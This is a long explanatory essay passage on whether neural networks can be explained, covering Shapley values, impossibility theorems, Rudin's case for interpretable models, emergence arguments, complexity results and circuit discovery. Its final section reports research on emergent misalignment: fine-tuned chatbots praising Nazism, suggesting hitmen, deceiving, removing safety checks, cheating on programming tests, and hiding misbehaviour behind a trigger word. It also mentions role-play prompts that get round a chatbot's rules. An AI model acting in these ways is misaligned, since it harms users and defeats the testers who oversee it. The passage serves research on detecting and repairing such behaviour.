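At the bank that requires both a job and a clean record, the job gets ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 0.5. At the bank that requires either one, it gets ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.5. The clean record also gets 0.5 at each bank, so the two explanations are identical. But if the applicant loses her job, the first bank will refuse her and the second will still lend to her.

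The arithmetic is correct. Shapley values divide the credit for an output fairly, but a fair division does not determine what would happen if one input changed. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes/no inputs from four upwards, there are rules and cases where an input irrelevant to the prediction gets a non-zero value while a relevant one gets zero.

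### A theorem about what attributions cannot tell

The lending network from the first section has the same problem with continuous inputs. One possible baseline is a successful applicant with an income of 0.8, a debt of 0.1 and a postcode rate of 0.5, whose score is 0.8. The refused applicant scored −0.7, and Shapley values divide the difference of −1.5 into −1.2 for her postcode, −0.25 for her income and −0.05 for her debt. This correctly ranks the postcode first. However, a small raise would not help her, because unit A would stay at zero, yet a reader could infer from the −0.25 that it would. The values also depend on the baseline. If she is compared with someone from a postcode with a rate of 0.95, her own postcode gets +0.15, as if it had counted in her favour.

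*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves how severe this problem can be for every method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

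Suppose someone sees only the attributions and wants to know whether the output rises or falls when one input changes a little. Let sensitivity be the probability of detecting a fall that she can count on whichever model she faces, and specificity the same for recognising a rise. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin would do as well. If she wants to be sure of catching 90% of the falls, she can count on recognising at most 10% of the rises.

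The theorem has two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around the applicant's case, and part of the baseline must lie outside the small range she is asking about. Second, the family of possible models must be able to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bends outside it, which networks of reasonable size can do. Given any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, the proof leaves the model unchanged near her and bends it elsewhere until the comparison with the baseline produces that attribution. Income can therefore get the same attribution in a model where a raise helps her and in one where it hurts her.

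This is a worst case, and training might not produce such models. A user who knows that the model is linear, for example, can learn what she wants to know from the attributions. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether the attributions showed if raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better on images.

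Their remedy is to test the model directly by running it many times on altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the networks that react to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly. A search for counterfactuals uses the same approach.

### When the tools disagree

For the refused applicant, the gradient for income is zero and the Shapley value is −0.25. Both are correct, but they measure different things, and the bank can put only one reason in its letter.

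For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, 21 of whom had often seen conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods. On a network that sorts news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the 11 top words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP largely agreed about which patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but Integrated Gradients and another gradient method ranked individual pixels in practically unrelated orders (0.001). The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would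 rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

### Rudin's alternative

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, advises against black boxes in such decisions partly because of the failings of explanation tools such as saliency maps. She argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could be used in its place. Even a map that does depend on the network may leave out important information. In her example, the maps of a dog photograph for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. They show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

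Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules do about as well. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and no arrest for everyone else. A defendant may well object to the rule about young men, but he can see it, whereas he would have to guess how COMPAS made its prediction.

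Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would only make companies report how accurate the interpretable models are. She expects interpretable models this accurate to exist in many fields because noisy data often allow many different models to perform about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO asked for a black box and an explanation of it. A team that included Rudin instead submitted an interpretable model that was just as accurate, and won a prize.

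*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 carefully chosen tabular datasets and got the best results from combinations of several kinds, which are hard for anyone to interpret. But its ranking depends on how often one model beats another, so a tiny lead that recurs on many datasets counts heavily, and a bank might gladly give up a tiny lead for a model it can interpret. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network built to be interpretable. The network beat the simpler interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tried, tied with one of them (logistic regression, a weighted sum of the inputs) on another, and matched or came slightly below the strongest black boxes on most. So the simplest models are sometimes less accurate, but a more elaborate interpretable model can close much of the gap.

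Rudin's mandate does not help much with images or language. The three rules work because "age" and "prior offences" already mean something, whereas a single pixel does not, since a bird may be anywhere in the photograph. Rudin agrees that a short list of pixels would make no sense. For images she points to networks with an extra layer that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical sparrow. These networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from, and they do base their answers on the comparisons. But the layers underneath, which determine what counts as similar, are still ordinary network layers. Language is harder still, because a word's contribution depends on the words around it and a chatbot has no fixed set of answers to write rules for.

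### Scores for the AI Act

For those networks, the choice is between attributions and newer research on internal computations, and lawyers now want to know whether attributions are good enough. Sovrano and colleagues scored ten methods against the AI Act. For Article 86, the right to an explanation of a decision, SHAP scored highest, at 0.80 out of 1. Anchors scored 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which uses Shapley values to build if-then rules, scored 0.67.

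Each method's total is the simple average of three marks. SHAP received 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness (how well the explanation withstands small changes and manipulation) and 0.60 for brevity, for a total of 0.80. LIME's total is 0.40. The marks are relative to the other methods in the comparison, and Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance. SHAP's full mark for faithfulness applies only to exact Shapley values, but most programs estimate them. Even an exact value can mislead an applicant who wants to know how a raise would affect the outcome.

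Averaging also lets an unfaithful explanation score well. An explanation with the lowest possible mark for faithfulness, 0.20, and full marks for the rest would score 0.73, ahead of every method except SHAP. The bank's false letter about low income is roughly such an explanation, because it is short and would not change if the bank sent it to everybody. A court applying the judgment in CK's case could not accept that letter, so an explanation should have to meet a faithfulness requirement before its other marks are counted.

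Recent measurements also cast doubt on the wide gap between SHAP and LIME. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found that both did far better than random scores. On house prices, each violated the paper's faithfulness test in 6% of cases, and on wine quality, SHAP violated it in 26% and LIME in 20%. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), the three features that LIME ranked highest for a neural network scored 0.98 for fidelity, against 0.84 for SHAP's top three. For a model made of decision trees, both tools scored about 0.62 whether the test removed three features or 82, so the test could not show which ranking was better. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features inside a language model. The scores were moderately good at identifying the features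 that mattered (a correlation of about 0.26) but did not help show which way those features pushed the output.

Researchers have not agreed on a single test of faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks that the output stays the same. Another removes those inputs and checks that the output changes. Suppose the explanation for the successful applicant names only her job. It fails the first test and passes the second at the bank that requires both a job and a clean record, but these results are reversed at the bank that requires only one of the two.

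Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of an explanation has to justify the choice of test. They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to state the principal reasons accurately. One US bank has proposed using a type of Shapley value to select the reasons. The purpose of the notices supports some of the choices in that procedure but leaves others open. A lender whose reasons fail one test may therefore be able to find another that they pass, unless a regulator chooses the test in advance.

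## The argument that emergence makes neural networks unexplainable

Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University Leicester, thinks that no better tool could overcome the failings of LIME, SHAP and saliency maps for large neural networks. In *Does current AI represent a dead end?*, an essay for BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, he attributes this to the nature of the networks. He concludes that responsible professionals should keep them out of serious applications. He makes exceptions for limited roles where the rest of a system reliably catches their errors, and for tasks such as weather forecasting, where people never expected certainty.

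### From emergence to "not explainable"

Boiten spent his first 20 years as a researcher on formal methods, which use mathematics and logic to check that software meets a precise specification. These methods rely on building software from separate parts. A programmer who needs a sorted list calls a sorting routine. She has to know that it sorts, but not how, and a colleague can verify the routine on its own. Boiten finds nothing comparable in a large network. Step by step, his argument runs as follows:

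1. Each unit of a large network follows a precise formula, but neither the formulas nor the connections between units help much in explaining what the whole network does. In this sense, its behaviour is *emergent*.
2. A system is *compositional* if people can understand it from the meanings of its parts and the way the parts fit together.
3. Emergence and compositionality are "almost exact opposites", so a large network is not compositional.
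4. Such a network therefore has no internal structure that relates meaningfully to what it does. It has no model of knowledge and no representation of any reasoning.
5. So nobody can explain its outputs. Adding a human supervisor helps little, because she can only work through the input data again herself.

The definition of emergence already contains much of the conclusion. If a system is emergent when its parts are of little help in explaining it, then anyone who calls a network emergent is already claiming that its parts will not explain it, and that claim needs evidence. Boiten points out that training sets the weights with almost no human input. This shows that nobody designed a meaningful structure, but training may have produced one anyway, much as evolution produced hearts and eyes without a designer.

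The conclusion is also too broad. The bank in the earlier example found with only six queries that its refused applicant would have got the loan with a postcode rate of 0.65. This explains an output, and it would be true even if the network had no internal structure. At most, the argument rules out explanations of how a network works inside, which is what NIST means by explainability. Engineers and security testers need these explanations most, and Boiten argues separately that testing cannot make up for their absence.

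### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of emergence, and the argument changes depending on which one Boiten means. A *strongly* emergent property has causal powers that do not come from the parts but can change what the parts do. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls this "uncomfortably like magic" and finds no thriving field of science that uses it.

He defines a second kind of emergence for the complex systems that scientists do study. A state of the whole system is *weakly* emergent if we can derive it from the rules that the parts follow and the external conditions (such as the starting state), but only by simulation. A simulation applies the rules to all the parts, step by step.

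Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, spreads wildly and throws off smaller patterns. As far as anyone knows, the only way to tell whether it will grow forever is to run the game, which shows that the pattern settles down after 1,103 steps. By contrast, if the rule were that every cell is alive at the next step, anyone could work out the result without running the game. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* calls properties with such a short derivation merely "resultant".

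In *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, Daria Kim (2024) applies these ideas to neural networks. A trained network can make predictions even though a single unit cannot, just as a house gives shelter even though a single brick does not. But the numbers in the network and the rules for combining them fully determine this ability, so she classes it as weakly emergent. In her view, "black box" means that people have little insight into what the numbers stand for, not that the network has some further power.

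If neural networks were strongly emergent, Boiten's conclusion would follow, because no study of the weights could explain their behaviour. But they are not strongly emergent, because their outputs are calculated from the weights and the input. Many chatbots choose their words partly at random, but that choice is also a step in the program.

Weak emergence describes networks better, but it does not lead to Boiten's conclusion. Simulating a network means running it, which usually takes seconds and gives the exact output. People still lack a shorter account of why the network produced that output. Kim's claim that networks are "reductively explainable" does not provide one, because it means that the parts and rules determine everything, which a printout of all weights and activations already shows. Bedau concedes that a simulation can be too detailed for anyone to follow, but adds that it can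 hide a simpler explanation at a higher level, so a system can be weakly emergent and still have such an explanation.

The Game of Life has such explanations. One five-cell pattern, the glider, moves diagonally across the grid, and other patterns fire gliders or destroy them. The game's inventor, John Conway, proved that people can arrange these patterns into logic gates, and the gates into a computer that can run any program. Someone who wants to know why such a computer added two numbers correctly can look at its gates and ignore the cells. Its behaviour can be emergent relative to the cells and compositional relative to the gates, so the two properties are compatible. The philosopher Nora Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* goes further and includes the existence of a shorter description of the system's states in the definition. That description need not be easy for people to understand,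 however.

People designed the gates, but nobody knows of any such structure in the R pentomino, even though both follow the same rules. Knowing that simple rules generate a complicated whole is therefore not enough to determine whether it has parts with a meaning, and somebody has to examine the whole to find out.

Dean Ball makes a related argument in *On AI "Black Boxes"*. He draws on computational irreducibility, the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea that there is no quicker way to find out what a system will do than to carry out all of its steps. Ball expects that people will never explain networks perfectly but will make them fairly predictable. Unlike Boiten, who wants professionals to stop using the networks, Ball wants lawmakers to stop demanding perfect explanations.

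### What a gas can and cannot show

The temperature of a gas is a simple test of whether emergence prevents explanation, because no single molecule has a temperature. The mathematics magazine Plus explains that the more vigorously a material's molecules move, the hotter the material is.

The explanation takes only a few steps. Suppose a cubic box with sides of length L holds N molecules of mass m. A molecule moving towards one wall at speed v bounces off and comes back after travelling a distance of 2L, so it hits the wall v/2L times a second. Each hit transfers a momentum of 2mv, which makes the average force mv²/L. Adding up the molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure p. On average, each of the three directions accounts for a third of a molecule's kinetic energy E, and with V for the volume of the box, the result is

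pV = ⅔ N E.

Measurements on thin gases show that pV = NkT, where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is a constant. Both equations hold if

E = (3/2) kT.

A sealed can bursts in a fire because the gas molecules inside it move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. We can understand this without following any particular molecule.

Boiten could reply that temperature is not emergent in his sense, because the molecules help to explain it. But people learned this only by finding the explanation, some two centuries after they began to use thermometers. Until then, temperature would have seemed to fit his definition.

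The gas example does not show that large networks have an explanation of this kind. By Bedau's definitions, the gas's temperature is resultant, because the derivation above is a short cut. The short cut works because the molecules are interchangeable and only their average matters. If two molecules swap speeds, the temperature stays the same. The weights of a trained network are not interchangeable, since shuffling them destroys what the network has learned. An explanation of a network would probably resemble the account of the gates in the Game of Life more closely.

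### Yampolskiy's two claims

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reaches a conclusion like Boiten's without relying on emergence. He makes two claims in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). *Unexplainability* means that for certain decisions made by an intelligent system, no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. *Incomprehensibility* means that for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any completely accurate explanation. He is mainly concerned with future systems far more intelligent than people and accepts that a program that plays noughts and crosses is explainable.

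His example of unexplainability is a mortgage lender whose network considers a hundred facts about each applicant. A report covering all hundred would be accurate but useless, like the printout of every weight. An explanation that names only the top two would be readable, but the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

Yampolskiy generalises this with an argument about data compression. He compares a useful explanation to a file compressed without losing information, because the explanation has to be shorter than the full model but keep everything relevant to the decision. No program can compress every file this way. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so at least one of the eight cannot have a shorter code of its own.

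This proves that some strings are incompressible, but not that a given bank's decisions are among them. An explanation of one decision also doesn't have to preserve the whole model, because an input can contribute to a score without affecting the decision. The anchor for the small lending network, a postcode rate of at least 0.87, leaves out most of the network, but it is completely accurate, and nothing it leaves out could have changed the applicant's refusal.

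To argue that people could not comprehend a superintelligent system's explanations, Yampolskiy compares them to a child asking where babies come from, whom an adult answers with a simplification or a story about a stork. He also treats an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was right. A chess program could justify giving up its queen by proving that this forces checkmate in 12 moves, but a proof can be too long for anyone to check. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements about numbers have no proof, and he infers that some decisions have no explanation.

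The comparison with children is plausible for some decisions of very capable systems. The inference from Gödel's theorem is weaker because it conflates whether a decision was good with why the system made it, two questions that Phillips and colleagues distinguish. Even if there is no proof that a move was the best one, there is always a finite record of the calculation that produced it.

Hardly any explanation meets a standard that forbids leaving things out. The explanation of why the can burst omits the path of every molecule. A report on a bridge collapse names a cracked bolt and omits the history of the steel. Yampolskiy acknowledges that his point is general. He calls people black boxes too, since they cannot say how they recognise a face, and he describes incomprehensibility as a result that also applies to science and social life. Because his point applies to people as well, it gives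 no reason to demand more of a neural network than of an engineer.

A fairer standard is whether the omitted details would change the answer to the question someone asked. The details would not matter for the can but might for the mortgage. Whether a short and sufficient reason exists in the mortgage case is a mathematical question about that network, and answering it can take a very long time.

### How hard it is to compute an explanation

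Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared three kinds of model by how quickly a computer can answer questions about their decisions. The models take yes/no inputs and give a yes/no output. For a refused loan, the questions are:

- *Smallest change:* Would changing at most k of the applicant's answers get her the loan?
- *Shortest sufficient reason:* Is there a set of at most k of her answers that guarantees the refusal, whatever the other answers are?
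- *Checking a reason:* Does this particular set of answers guarantee the refusal?
- *Counting:* Of all possible applicants who share these answers, how many get the loan?

| | Decision tree | Weighted sum with a threshold | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Shortest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
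| Counting | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete question, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but no method quickly finds one in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For a coNP-complete question, such as whether a proposed reason guarantees a loan refusal, a computer can quickly check a counterexample (an applicant who matches the reason and still gets the loan), but ruling out all counterexamples may take very long. Counting solutions (#P) and finding the shortest reason for a network's decision (Σ₂ᵖ) are thought to be harder than finding one solution, and to remain hard even for a computer that could answer any NP question instantly.

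Questions about neural networks are hard to answer because the networks can compute any logical formula. If x and y are each 0 or 1, a unit that computes max(0, x + y − 1) outputs 1 only when both are 1, so it acts as an "and". One can therefore build a network that outputs 1 only for solutions to a difficult logic puzzle. To find out whether any change to a non-solution would make this network output 1, one must find out whether the puzzle has a solution.

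The results support the common view that networks are harder to explain than simpler models, but some of the same problems are hard for simpler models too. The shortest sufficient reason is already hard to find for decision trees, which people usually regard as explainable. Counting is also hard for weighted sums, although a computer can quickly get a close estimate for them, which it cannot do for networks in general. Deeper networks can also be harder to explain. Under a further unproved assumption, Barceló and colleagues show that the smallest change is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for those with six, provided that the weights do not have too many digits.

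All of this concerns the worst case. A question is hard if no method answers it quickly for every network, including networks that encode puzzles, but it may be easy for the bank's own network. The number of inputs also matters, because a computer can try all 4,096 possible applicants when there are 12 yes/no inputs, but not the about 10³⁰ possible when there are a hundred. The bank may also not need the shortest reason or the smallest change, since a slightly longer reason can still be true and readable. Barceló and colleagues say that their measure is not a definition of interpretability, because it leaves out whether people understand the answers.

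A recent discovery weakens some related results but not these. Computer scientists often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve the logic problem 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The problem is to decide whether a list of conditions, each on three yes/no variables, can all hold at once. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the same month. Estimates of how long an explanation must take are no longer supported if they assumed the hypothesis.

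These questions are NP-hard even if the hypothesis is false, and whether P equals NP is still unknown. A method that takes less than exponential time can still be far too slow. If the number of steps grew as 2 to the power of √n, for example, a problem with n = 10,000 would take about 10³⁰ steps.

### Finding the part that does the work

Those questions are about the inputs to the network as a whole. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability explain a network's behaviour through its internal computations. They often look for a *circuit*, a small set of units that produces a particular behaviour. In the small lending network, unit B alone is a circuit for the applicant's refusal, because her score would still be −0.7 without unit A but would be +0.5 without unit B.

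That circuit explains her case but not every applicant's. An applicant with an income of 0.8, a debt of 0.1 and a postcode rate of 0.7 scores +0.2 and gets the loan. With B alone, the score would be −0.1. A circuit can therefore match the network on every case a researcher tries and still fail on others.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output on one input. The problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit must do this on every input. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can reliably get close to the smallest circuit, in any of the five senses of "close" that they considered.

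They also found that many of these questions stay hard for networks with few layers, under an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that assumption, so the refutation of the hypothesis removes one reason to believe the assumption without showing that it is false.

A computer can answer some useful questions quickly. It can find the units that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another. It can also find a circuit that reproduces the output on one input, along with at least one unit that the circuit cannot do without. One way is to remove units one at a time until the output changes. The circuit then consists of the remaining units and the last one removed, which is the indispensable unit. The circuit may contain many superfluous units, but an engineer now knows one place where an intervention will change its output.

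Adolfi and colleagues think that popular search methods, which also remove components one by one, succeed at this easier task but do not find the smallest or most general circuit. They conclude that the hardness results should not "paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier than the worst case, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Others are working on search methods with guarantees, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

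Finding a circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour may not be enough to establish how the network works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes small networks trained to compute two-input logic gates. In one search, the researchers looked for circuits that reproduced a gate perfectly, then tried to interpret them. In another, they started from possible algorithms and tried to match them to the network. Multiple circuits and multiple interpretations could fit the same behaviour. A convincing explanation therefore also has to predict what happens when someone changes the part it describes.

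This gives a way to test the step in Boiten's argument that does not follow from any definition, which is the claim that large neural networks have no internal structure that relates to what they do. If researchers can say what a part of a network does, change that part and get the change in behaviour they predicted, then the claim is false for that behaviour. Researchers have attempted this with the way a chatbot does sums.

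## Training on insecure code: an unexpected behaviour later partly explained

In February 2025, researchers reported that chatbots they had trained to write computer code with security holes also began to praise Nazi ideology and suggest hiring a hitman. A chatbot's makers expect it to do arithmetic, so they know what they are trying to explain, but nobody had asked for this behaviour. Other researchers then searched the networks for the cause and found part of it.

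### Six thousand insecure answers

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on a small, specialised set of examples. The set paired 6,000 requests for coding help with answers that contained a security hole and did not mention it. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets everyone on the computer change the copy.

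As intended, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of test cases. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o itself scored each answer from 0 to 100, once for how well it matched human values and once for whether it made sense. The researchers dropped the incoherent answers and counted the remaining ones as misaligned if they scored below 30 for values. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned version gave them 20% of the time. A fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time. Betley and colleagues call the effect *emergent misalignment*.

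They also trained three kinds of control model, none of which behaved in this way. The first learned from secure code. The second learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had asked for security holes, for instance for teaching. The third learned to comply with harmful requests, but it didn't volunteer harm when asked innocent questions. The insecure-code models mostly refused openly harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent ones. Since the same code had no such effect when users had asked for it, Betley and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the intent the answers seem to show.

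With suitable training data, a model misbehaves only when the user's message contains a certain trigger word, so a tester who doesn't know the word could ask all eight questions and find nothing wrong.

### Whether anyone saw it coming

The researchers write in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had predicted this behaviour. *Nature* also published the referees' reports. One referee called the jump from insecure code to misanthropy "very surprising". Another was less impressed, because earlier research had found a single direction in a network's internal activity that controls whether it refuses a request. This referee argued that if a narrow dataset can switch off refusal, it is no surprise that the damage spreads.

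That argument fits the third control group better than the insecure-code models. A chatbot that has lost its ability to refuse should comply with harmful requests, but the insecure-code models still refused most of them. Even if the referee's explanation is correct, it was not a prediction, because the referee offered it after seeing the result.

Betley and colleagues found out what GPT-4o would say about husbands or world rulers by training it on the 6,000 examples and then asking it. Nobody had worked this out beforehand from the model's weights and the examples. This is close to what Bedau calls weak emergence.

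The second referee also objected to the word "emergent". Language-model researchers mostly use it in the sense of Wei and colleagues (2022), who call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. The label is defensible on that definition, since the effect is nearly absent in GPT-4o-mini and strongest in GPT-4.1. But as Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued, how sudden such a change looks can depend on the measure. Suppose that four models of increasing size get 50%, 65%, 80% and 95% of the digits right in five-digit answers. If the errors are independent, the models get the whole answer right 3%, 12%, 33% and 77% of the time. Counting only completely correct answers makes the ability seem to appear suddenly, although accuracy per digit rose in equal steps. A smoother measure would have made the rise easier to foresee, but only for someone who already knew which ability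 to measure.

### A villain among two million features

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that the effect was not peculiar to code. Wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had it too. They then compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. For this they used a tool that breaks the activity down into *features*, patterns that people can often put a name to. They proceeded as follows:

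1. They ran both versions of the model on 44 questions and measured the activity of 2.1 million features in a middle layer.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They strengthened each of these in the original model by changing the layer's activations from h to h + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the feature.
4. They kept the ten features that had the most control over misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
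5. They looked up the texts on which these ten were most active.

The most powerful feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or a villain in a story. It also responds to prompts that try to get round a chatbot's rules by asking it to play a character without any. Wang and colleagues named this feature the "toxic persona". Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm and satirical bad advice.

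When OpenAI researchers strengthened the toxic persona in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers without any training on insecure code. Suppressing the persona in the fine-tuned models made misaligned answers rarer. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), such answers almost disappeared in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

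These results refute Boiten's claim that large networks have no meaningful internal structure, at least for this behaviour. But the researchers did not trace the steps from the feature to the words of an answer, and they suggest that doing so may require research on circuits.

Their explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many characters from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the training error, because it makes insecure answers more likely, but it also brings out that character's opinions on other subjects. In a made-up example, the model is a mixture of a helpful character and a malicious one, with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of the helpful one. Asked for ordinary code, the helpful character writes something insecure 5% of the time and the malicious one 80% of the time. Each insecure training example therefore multiplies the odds of the malicious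 character by 80/5 = 16. After three examples, the odds are 4,096 to 999 in its favour, a probability of about 80%. If the user has asked for a security hole, both characters supply one and the odds stay the same, which would explain the result in the second control group.

According to the calculation, the malicious character should be almost certain after 6,000 examples, but only a fifth of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. The second referee similarly objected that the supposed personas were not consistently dominant.

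OpenAI later found that its first explanation was incomplete. In December 2025, its *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activity had fallen most. The one that fell furthest is normally most active at the marker that opens each of the chatbot's replies. Restoring it reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in all the models tested. But suppressing such features in the original model often did little harm, so they seem to protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona drives it.

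### A repair that needed no explanation

Reversing the misalignment took far less training than causing it. After Wang and colleagues retrained the model on 120 examples of secure code, they found only one misaligned answer, and that one was ambiguous. A similar number of examples of correct health advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code. After longer retraining on health advice, the model still wrote insecure code more often than one retrained on secure code, so some effect of the original training remained.

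A developer could have made this repair without knowing about any feature. The explanation is more useful for noticing that something is wrong. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Misaligned answers appeared when bad health advice made up 25% of the data, but insecure code had to reach 75%. The toxic persona feature was clearly more active at 5%, when the models still gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. It was also more active in a GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model gave no misaligned answers to the questions either, but it was more likely to deceive and to remove safety checks.

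The researchers acknowledge that this search was easy. They knew which behaviour they were looking for, had questions that reliably provoked it, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. Outside testers often have none of these advantages.

### Replications and rival explanations

The toxic persona might not be special, because pushing a network's activations hard enough in any direction is likely to make something go wrong. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this on openly available models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Randomly chosen features caused misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2% to 5% for features chosen for their apparent meaning. The strongest feature, in Google's Gemma 3, reached 62%, while fine-tuning on bad advice had produced no more than 35% in any of the four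 models studied. Suppressing a feature in the older Gemma 2 reduced misaligned answers from its misaligned versions to about 1%.

However, the features that were best at causing misalignment were not always good at removing it. A feature may be able to produce a behaviour without having caused it in a particular model. An explanation that names such a feature as the cause would fail NIST's accuracy principle, even if an experiment had shown that the feature could produce the behaviour.

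Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts of the network involved. They trained three copies of a small model on different kinds of bad advice and ranked 368 attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Three heads were among the top five in every copy. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

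| Bad advice about | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These figures come from only nine questions, each asked 16 times. They suggest that similar parts of the model contribute to the behaviour after different kinds of training, but that the five heads are not the whole cause.

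*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. This cannot fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues got about as much of it from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Soligo and colleagues, cited in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), argue that the training produces a broadly bad model, rather than one that is bad only at code, because general misalignment is a more stable solution than narrow misalignment and achieves a lower training error. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) casts doubt on whether the persona explanations will generalise, since they depend heavily on particular training datasets.

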